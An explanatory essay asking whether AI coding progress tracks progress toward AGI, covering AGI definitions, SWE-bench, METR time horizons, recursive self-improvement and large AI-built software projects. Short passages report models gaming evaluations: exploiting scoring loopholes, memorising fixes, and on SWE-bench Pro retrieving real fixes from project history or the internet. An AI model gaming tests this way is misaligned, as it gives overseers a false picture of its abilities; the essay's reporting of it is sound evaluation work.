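# Is coding automation a good proxy for progress toward artificial general intelligence?

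## What would make coding a good proxy for progress toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Nobody can measure progress toward it directly, so many forecasters and investors now watch computer programming, which they can measure. AI companies publish coding test scores and can count how much of their own code AI models write. Coding then serves as a proxy, which is something people observe in place of something harder to observe. It is a useful proxy only while progress in coding and progress toward AGI move together.

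A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model passes if its fix gets through the project's own tests. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports that SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to near 100% in two years. A coding agent is a model with tools that let it open and change files, run the program, look at the errors and try again, whereas an early chatbot could only suggest text for a person to paste. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

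A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. METR, an organization that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. Anthropic gives 12 hours for its Claude Opus 4.6.

### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence almost anywhere. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Its meaning has since shifted. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen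 Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in either statement.

What a proxy for AGI has to track depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A proxy for that should track the value of all the work AI can do, and software is only part of that work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a cruder economic definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which a very good coding product might conceivably meet alone. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject this kind of test because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn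 billions.

Another approach defines AGI by the work it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Replacement AI" if it does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* sets a much lower bar, requiring an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. It concedes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A proxy for AGI defined by work has to sample the range of things people do in their jobs, and coding samples little of it. Even the full set of benchmarks for AI agents, which lean heavily toward software engineering, covers only 56.5% of work activities, according to a study described in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*.

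Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across cognitive domains. They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and weight each at 10%. Programming is not one of the ten. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have overtaken these scores, but the unevenness matters more here than the totals because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses, definitions of this kind require parity in every ability. Burnell and colleagues likewise rank a system against a sample of adults on ten faculties, including social cognition and attention, and expect a system with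 a serious weakness in any one of them to fail at some real tasks.

Coding fits this last family worst. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how practitioners load entire codebases into a model's context window (the text it can take in at one time), using its large working memory to make up for missing long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model can become a far better programmer this way without any improvement in long-term memory, its weakest faculty.

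### Three claims about coding

People who treat coding as a sign of approaching AGI tend to have one of three claims in mind, and they often switch between them.

Coding would be a good proxy if coding ability reflected general ability. Musser reports a similar argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who suggests that language is "AGI-complete" because a model must learn so much about the world to predict text well that it gains much broader abilities. The same might be true of programming. Someone who writes billing software for a hospital has to understand billing, interpret vague requests and notice their own mistakes. But the analogy proves little by itself. A pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, and people who lose their language to brain damage can still play chess.

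If an experiment showed that extra training on code alone improved a model's performance at unrelated work, that would be good evidence for the general-ability claim. Scores that rise together across many models are weaker evidence, because another factor may be raising them all. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that a variety of capabilities were highly correlated with the computing power used in a model's initial training. That correlation can weaken if developers switch to more specific methods, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including refining models for specific tasks. Coding scores that kept rising while other abilities did not improve would be strong evidence against the claim.

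A different claim is that software engineering is the first occupation to be automated and that others will follow. In a viral post of February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called software engineers "the first domino". Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, object to inferring models' effect on work from what they can do, and the effect on jobs in general from the effect on coding jobs. The claim would gain support if other occupations went through the same stages as software after a fairly short lag. It would be weaker if they did not catch up, or if software went first for reasons that don't apply to other occupations.

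Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research may well be automated before most other work. They point out that it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, that automating it would give a company a large competitive edge, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. These are good reasons to expect AI companies' own work to be automated early, but they are also reasons to doubt that work such as nursing or litigation will be automated soon after.

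The remaining claim is that automated coding speeds up AI research, and that faster research brings about AGI. This could be true even if coding does not resemble any other work. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. Supporting the claim about research would take measured gains in research results, rather than in lines of code, and signs that models are taking over the parts of research other than programming. Anthropic separates engineering (writing code, running infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments and interpreting them), and reports that large gaps remain in both when Claude has to choose goals. If the speed of research depends mainly on the ability to choose goals, or on the computing power available for experiments, automated coding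 will increase it only a little.

Faster research might also produce progress in the wrong capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value across the economy. In the paper's models, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not.

Any of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose that coding does reflect general ability, but banks and hospitals adopt AI slowly and a shortage of computing power holds research back. Coding scores would then accurately measure AI's general level, but neither Shumer's sequence of automation nor faster research would follow. Or suppose that developers automate one occupation after another by building new training tasks for each, starting with software because its tasks were the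 cheapest to build. Shumer's sequence would then come true even though nothing had carried over from coding to the other occupations and AI research had not sped up. Or models might become superb at improving training algorithms but stay mediocre at almost everything else. Research would then accelerate, but we could infer almost nothing from coding about how general those models were. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this when they say that "Recursive AI", which runs the entire research cycle without people, could arrive before or after AGI.

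So the evidence a forecaster needs depends on the claim. If coding is a measure of general ability, the forecaster needs to know whether today's coding models are also good at other work, such as drafting contracts. That hardly matters if coding is instead a cause of later progress, in which case the forecaster needs to know how fast the AI companies' research is moving.

### What happens when developers train for the measure

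A proxy can stop working because people rely on it. Writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities try to use them to guide policy. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Coding scores are a target, since developers advertise them and use them to sell coding products. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data very similar or identical to the test questions. OpenAI has declared SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark described above, contaminated because models could reproduce the original fixes word for word from a task's identification number. A model may also exploit a flaw in the scoring to get credit without doing the task. Bengio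 and colleagues report that exploiting loopholes in evaluations has become more common.

There are decent defenses against this. Burnell and colleagues recommend using private test questions that no model has seen and having an independent party audit the results. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones.

These defenses don't prevent a subtler failure that involves no cheating. Suppose a company builds a vast collection of programming exercises and trains a model on them by reinforcement learning. The model becomes a better programmer, and a private exam confirms it. But its coding score may no longer be a good guide to its other abilities, because the training may have improved its coding without improving them.

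The choice of tests adds to the problem. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which limits them to clean tasks with definite answers. One remedy is to test models in areas where developers have not concentrated. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an entrepreneurship professor did this informally with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, choosing tasks outside code and video because developers had concentrated on those. The model's business plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had written it. Its research paper had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every critique with a new analysis and never cut anything. Its first version of a literature course was accurate but joyless. This is only one person's trial, but a coding score would not have shown these strengths and weaknesses.

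### Ability, delegated work and jobs

Claims about automation also confuse what a model can do, what work people give it, and what happens to the people who used to do that work. Benchmarks and time horizons are evidence about the first. Even OpenAI's GDPval, which spans 44 occupations, tests single tasks attempted once, as Vredenburgh and Wong note, and a job is more than a series of such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues likewise separate ability from use in research. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, but add that people might still do the work because of regulation or slow adoption.

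The share of code that AI writes measures how much coding engineers delegate, and it does not translate directly into productivity. Anthropic put that share at more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one incentive to inflate the figure.

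Jobs are an even less direct measure of AI's abilities. Vredenburgh and Wong point to virtual reality, which technology leaders once promoted as the next computing platform for work but which most businesses never adopted widely, partly because it was expensive and hard to fit into existing systems. A job can also remain while its tasks change. Coders told the researchers that they feared becoming "babysitters" for AI who only check its output. Employment statistics would not show that change, even though AI would be doing most of the programming.

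### The meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Discussions of the research claim rely on the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which writers use in different senses. The idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularizing the phrase and perhaps coining it in 2001.

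In the loosest usage, any AI contribution to AI research counts as recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI facilitating its own research and development, with full autonomy as a special case. By this definition, it is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that "we are not there yet". But a month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting on the same company, applied the term to AI that merely helps to speed up AI research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems.

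Writers also disagree about what the "self" in self-improvement means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. Others treat acceleration as the essential feature, whether or not people remain involved.

The confusion probably starts with Good, whose argument combines a machine that takes over the design work, a series of better and better machines, and an explosive pace. Later writers have kept different parts of this argument. Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation need not produce an explosion if new ideas become harder to find. They avoid the phrase and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labor or computing power.

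The loose usage can mislead anyone who treats coding as a proxy, because it already covers a company whose engineers use coding agents to build the next model. In March 2026, Elon Musk said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that "every successive model is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated.

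## What kinds of work does coding include?

People use "coding" to mean either writing instructions in a programming language or the whole job of a software engineer, which also includes choosing what to build, designing tests and keeping the system running. AI models are much better at writing code than at the rest of the job, so whether a claim about AI's coding ability is true depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

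### From a customer's request to a maintained feature

A small feature in an imaginary online invoicing product might begin when a plumber writes in to say that she keeps forgetting to bill her regular customers, and asks whether the program could do it for her. Someone has to work out whether she wants a reminder, a draft to approve or an invoice that is sent automatically, and she may not know until she has tried one. Someone also has to decide whether the feature is worth building, and what it should do when an invoice is due on the 31st but the month has only 30 days. The obvious place to run it may be a server that everyone on the team knows is unreliable, though nobody has written that down.

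By the time anyone starts writing code, most of the vague questions have answers. The feature needs a form, a new database table and a program that runs every night. Thousands of existing products contain something similar. A test can set the clock to 30 April and confirm that exactly one invoice goes out. The tests are harder to check than the code, because tests that omit a case still pass. A colleague reviews the change, and the team releases it to a small share of customers. The feature then has to keep working for years while tax rules, email providers and the rest of the product change. One autumn, a few customers receive the same invoice twice because the clocks went back during the nightly run. An engineer might need two days to reproduce that bug and ten minutes to fix it.

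| Step | How well specified | Cost of checking the result | New ideas needed | Unwritten context needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Poorly | High: the customer has to try it | Some | A lot |
| Deciding and designing | Partly | High: a bad choice may take months to show | Some | A lot |
| Writing the code | Well, given the design | Low: run the tests | Few | Some |
| Writing the tests | Fairly well | Medium: a gap causes no error | Few | Some |
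| Reviewing the change | Partly | Medium: missed flaws surface later | Few | A lot |
| Releasing and operating it | Partly | High: needs real customers | Few | A lot |
| Fixing a reported bug | Well, once someone reproduces it | Low after that | Few | Some |
| Maintaining it for years | Poorly | High: takes years | Some | A lot |

These are rough ratings for an ordinary business feature. A new database engine would need far more new ideas at almost every step. SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, mostly tests the work in the rows for writing code and fixing reported bugs.

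How much coding agents help also depends on the kind of software. In *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks four kinds of work by how much agents speed them up. Web pages gain most, because an agent can open its own page in a browser, see what is wrong and try again. The servers behind those pages gain less, because a subtle bug there can corrupt a database and show up only later as an occasional wrong answer. Infrastructure work, such as keeping a shop with 10,000 active users available 99.99% of the time, gains even less, because engineers often need a period of testing and experiment to get it right, and fast coding does little to shorten that. Research gains least. Ng now asks web page teams to work dramatically faster than a year ago, but he has raised his expectations of research teams much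 less. The ranking is one manager's judgment, not a measurement, though it roughly matches the ratings above.

### Tasks that an AI can check as it works

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, divides tasks mainly by who can check the result. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) ("SWE" stands for software engineering), he distinguishes three kinds:

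- Easily checked tasks, whose results an AI can test quickly, cheaply and reliably while it works. Making a new program print exactly what an old one prints is an example.
- Tasks that developers can score but the AI cannot easily check itself. Suppose that engineers already know what caused an old server failure and ask a model to find the cause from the logs. They can mark its answer, but the model gets no sign while working that it is on the wrong track.
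- Tasks that are harder for anyone to check, such as choosing a design that will still be easy to extend in three years.

Greenblatt thinks that performance drops sharply once the AI can no longer check its own work, and that it matters much less whether developers also struggle to score the task. If he is right, a task can be hard for current models even when it has a good answer key.

Easily checked tasks are tractable because an AI can work on them in a loop. It writes tests, runs its program against them, revises the program based on what failed, and runs the tests again, for days if necessary. It can also improve the tests as it goes, or have several AIs write tests independently so that one AI's misunderstanding doesn't affect them all. The loop works when good tests are fairly easy to write and take few resources to run, and when small fixes add up to a finished product.

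Suppose that a project takes 500 steps, that a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and that any uncorrected mistake ruins the project. The model then succeeds less than 1% of the time. If tests catch 99 of every 100 mistakes and the model repairs each one they catch, it succeeds about 95% of the time, even though it is no better at any single step. Greenblatt observes that on other kinds of work, models make similarly poor decisions and have a hard time noticing them.

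His other dimension is ideation, or how much a task depends on ideas that are not already on the internet. A lot of software consists of many separate, tedious pieces that an AI can build one at a time. Software that depends on clever algorithms, or that coordinates many computers at once, is much harder to build that way, because someone has to understand the whole before the parts make sense.

Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas, given a good setup and a budget similar to the cost of hiring a person. He put this horizon at about 20 times the one on METR's task suite and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about four times. He also thinks that horizons on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies are a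 third to a half as long as on METR's suite. By these estimates, the same models' horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between the two kinds of technical work, a difference that a single measure of coding ability would not show.

The horizons are also much shorter at higher success rates. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt expected horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. He admits that "reliability" is slightly misleading, because the failures come mostly from some tasks being harder for the AI than others. A model with a 50% horizon of one year may complete one year-long project and fail at another, and a manager may not know in advance which one it will complete.

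These estimates rest partly on Greenblatt's own trials. Using software he wrote to coordinate many AI agents, he had them work on two easily checked software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing initial guidance, and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to continue when they stopped too early.

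He also gave the agents the hard AI research task of improving something that people had already optimized well. They made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress. This task was also easy to check, so a lack of feedback cannot explain the difference. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Part of the difference may be that there was less left to improve.

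All of this is one researcher's informal experience. Greenblatt did not say what the tasks were, and he estimated the human working time himself, so nobody else can check the figures.

### Three tests of large-scale coding

Other large projects are better documented. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

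Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback around the agents. He found that the program checking their work had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini therefore compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established and trusted compiler, and only the rest with Claude's. If the result failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled. This turned one task that was hard to check into many that were easy to check, but it required a finished compiler, and few projects already have a finished version of what they are trying to build.

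The compiler never became a full replacement for GCC. GCC produces more efficient code even with all its optimizations disabled, and late in the compiler's development, new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He argued that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important (summarized in Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

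Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, turns this sort of project into a repeatable test. The model must recreate an entire program, one of 25 that range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages. It can read the original's documentation and run it as often as it likes, but it never sees the source code, so it has to work out its own structure. The copy succeeds only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test. On average, the model never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by memorizing answers.

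Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours and for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The benchmark's strict rule still counts this as a failure, because even the best versions passed only 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs. Stronger models have appeared since.

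The human times are guesses. Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's creators, said on an Epoch AI podcast that his estimate for a program of similar size was "extremely speculative". The models have also probably seen the original programs during training. However, they recreated several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed to recreate some that did. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

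The third project, Bun, is a program in daily use that runs software written in JavaScript. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken a small team a full year, during which they could have done little else.

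Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, had it analyze how every piece of data in the program uses memory, and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for faults, seeing only the changed code and not the first copy's reasoning. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Nothing worked at that point, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors before it could start on the failing tests. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and corrected the procedure when it went wrong, as it did early on when some agents ran commands that disrupted other agents' work.

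The approach was possible because Bun's tests, with about a million individual checks, happen to be written in TypeScript, a language closely related to JavaScript, so the same tests could be run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the job, so his account is not neutral. But the result is public, and Willison (2026) found the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. Bun was not the only such case, as Anthropic reports that its developers individually translated ten code packages in a single month.

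### Projects and the tasks inside them

In all three projects, somebody had already settled what the finished program should do. Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the startup behind Google Docs, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that most large projects aren't like that. He compares two of his own. The first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, took three people about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads and dealt with problems as they came up. Scalyr, a service for searching the records that large web applications produce, took roughly 100 person-years.

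Newman argues that an AI able to manage a one-month project would not necessarily be able to manage a much larger one by applying the same skills for longer. He says the skills that sufficed for Writely would have been hopeless at Scalyr. Scalyr ran on thousands of servers, and engineers could not have kept up by fixing faults one at a time, so they had to look over a month of failures and find a single change that would remove an entire category. When the company's largest customer left, the founders spent months deciding what their real advantage was, then several years rebuilding the product around it. Newman adds that an engineer who finishes a small piece of a project understands the rest slightly better, and twenty such gains may lead to a new design. If an agent does the piece and then loses its memory of the work, that understanding is lost.

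The newer results weaken part of this argument. Greenblatt's trials and the Bun translation suggest that size alone is much less of an obstacle than Newman supposed, provided that the goal is clear and tests can catch mistakes. They don't weaken the part about deciding what to do, which Bun illustrates well. Sumner made the sort of judgment Newman describes before Claude translated the first file. He looked at a long list of crashes and memory leaks, saw that many had the same underlying cause, and concluded that one change of language would prevent most of them.

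Projects of 100 person-years may not be the right standard. A reader who works in language-model research replied to Newman that projects in that field usually last three or four months and split up easily, which could make AI research easier to automate than software engineering as a whole.

This dispute rests on a distinction that Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a major IBM operating system, drew in the 1980s between the essential and accidental difficulties of software. According to Alenezi's summary in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026), essential difficulty comes from the conceptual structure of the problem, and better tools alone cannot remove it. Accidental difficulty comes from the means of writing programs, such as awkward languages and slow machines. Brooks concluded that no single technology would make programmers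 ten times as productive. In the invoicing example, deciding what the plumber needs is an essential difficulty, while remembering how to schedule a nightly program is an accidental one.

Translating Bun from Zig to Rust involved almost entirely what Brooks calls accidental difficulty, because the Zig version already contained the answers to the conceptual questions. MirrorCode involves more essential difficulty, since the model has to invent a structure, but the original program still determines how the new one must behave. AI could prove Brooks wrong if it also became good at the conceptual work, which no earlier programming tool could attempt. Greenblatt's experience suggests that AI is improving more slowly at this work. He finds models' taste and judgment poor in many areas and improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out long tasks. On loosely specified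 software work, he often finds that taste is their main limitation.

### How engineers spend their time

The effect of AI that writes code depends on how much of their time engineers spend writing it. If AI cut that time to zero, an engineer who spends 30% of their time writing code could do about 1.4 times as much work, and one who spends 80% could do five times as much. One programmer who commented on Newman's essay said that AI wrote more than 90% of his code but didn't speed him up at all, because writing code had never been a large part of his work.

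Even Google, which employs researchers to study its own engineers, has only partial measurements of their work. Ciera Jaspan, one of those researchers, spoke to Verdecchia and Bogner in August 2026 (*Empirical Software Engineering in Practice*, 2026). She can measure how long reviews of code changes take at Google (the median is five minutes) and how long finished code waits before it reaches customers. But she knows of no way to measure the whole process from the first idea to full release, or how much time goes into ideas that a company later abandons.

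Jaspan also remarked that Google has a list of critical tasks its software engineers perform and that AI is "doing 3 of these 30". She said this as an aside in an answer about education. Someone had asked her the day before how to teach engineers now that AI does everything, and she argued that universities had concentrated on exactly those three tasks and neglected the rest. She did not list the 30 tasks, say how long each takes, or explain what counts as AI doing one, so her remark does not show that AI has automated a tenth of software engineering. The three tasks could easily take up half of an engineer's day. She also expects AI to take over some of the others.

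Her team has also tried for years to measure code quality. They tested possible measures against reference data they had collected from surveys, interviews and engineers' diaries, but none worked. Her colleague Collin Green says that everyone at the company wants such a measure, to show that working faster has not made the code worse. An AI agent would also need one before it could use the test-and-fix loop to write code that people can still maintain years later.

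## How much of coding have AI models automated?

Nobody has measured how much of the world's programming AI now does. The closest estimate comes from a survey of 1,149 people by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that respondents estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their 2025 code. That figure combines automation with assistance and relies on people's memory. Benchmarks, company records and experiments with working developers give firmer numbers, but these range from nearly everything to very little, mostly because they count different things.

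### Bug-fixing benchmarks

Through 2024 and 2025, AI companies usually announced a new coding model with its score on SWE-bench Verified. This is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had checked to screen out tests that would reject a valid fix. All the tasks are in Python and come from 12 open-source projects. They are also small. In a sample METR examined, the original programmer's fix changed about 17 lines on average. The best models solved roughly half of the tasks in early 2025 and nearly all of them little more than a year later.

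OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. It found that models had memorized some of the fixes. It also audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and concluded that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model therefore can't score much above 84% without passing some of the flawed tests, either by luck or because it memorized the original fix, so gains beyond that point are poor evidence of better programming.

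Many developers moved on to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. It also has faults. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, describes models looking up the answers. Some found the real fix in the project's stored history, and others could download the repaired code from the internet. CAIS closed both routes in its own copy of the benchmark, but warns that other copies may still be open and that stronger models may find new ways to cheat.

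Scores on SWE-bench Pro also depend on the software around the model. CAIS gives every model the same setup, with a command line and no other tools. With that setup, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 50.5%. The companies themselves reported 53.4% and 57.7%, which reverses the order. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 went from 38.3% to 50.7% when CAIS ran it in OpenAI's coding agent. So a difference of a few points between the scores two companies announce may not reflect a difference between the models.

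### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Open-source projects apply a higher standard than passing even a sound test. A programmer proposes edits to a project by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the official code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems.

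METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but a small subset of the pull requests had passed the automated tests.

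Maintainers disagree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose solutions were accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores (35 points without the adjustment), and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

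Some of the rejected code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions broke something else in the program or did not fix the bug. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of solutions that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality, an improvement that the acceptance rate alone does not show.

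The merge rate also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference mostly disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

METR cautions that its main result comes from models that had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor normally would. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the human fixes. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so the study is more useful for interpreting benchmark scores than for judging what models can do in late 2026.

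### Time horizons

SWE-bench tasks are nearly all short, so they can't show whether models are managing longer work. METR's time horizons address this. The method, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, starts with skilled people doing a large set of mostly software tasks while METR times them. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed:

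p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 10 hours and β is 0.86, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. These numbers are roughly realistic, since the 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

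Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model's 80% horizon may fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limits. Success on the long tasks flattens the whole curve, which lowers the estimated success rate on short tasks even if the model does them as well as before.

Time horizons have grown very fast. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour in early 2025, and GPT-5 about three and a half hours that August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the series in January and found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

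Doubling a model's time horizon takes a larger gain in ability at some task lengths than at others, though. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range in 2024, so part of the rapid growth since then probably comes from how unevenly difficulty rises across the tasks. That can't explain all of the growth, because the best horizon rose from one hour to 12 over the following year, still doubling about every 100 days.

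The larger problem is that the tasks are now too easy for the strongest models. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks METR (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. METR needs many tasks that a model fails to estimate the length at which it fails half the time. With only a few failures, each one changes the estimate a lot, and some may come from faulty tasks. The estimate also depends more on statistical choices that used to matter little. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in the fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Claude Mythos Preview passed that limit in spring 2026, so METR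 could report only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

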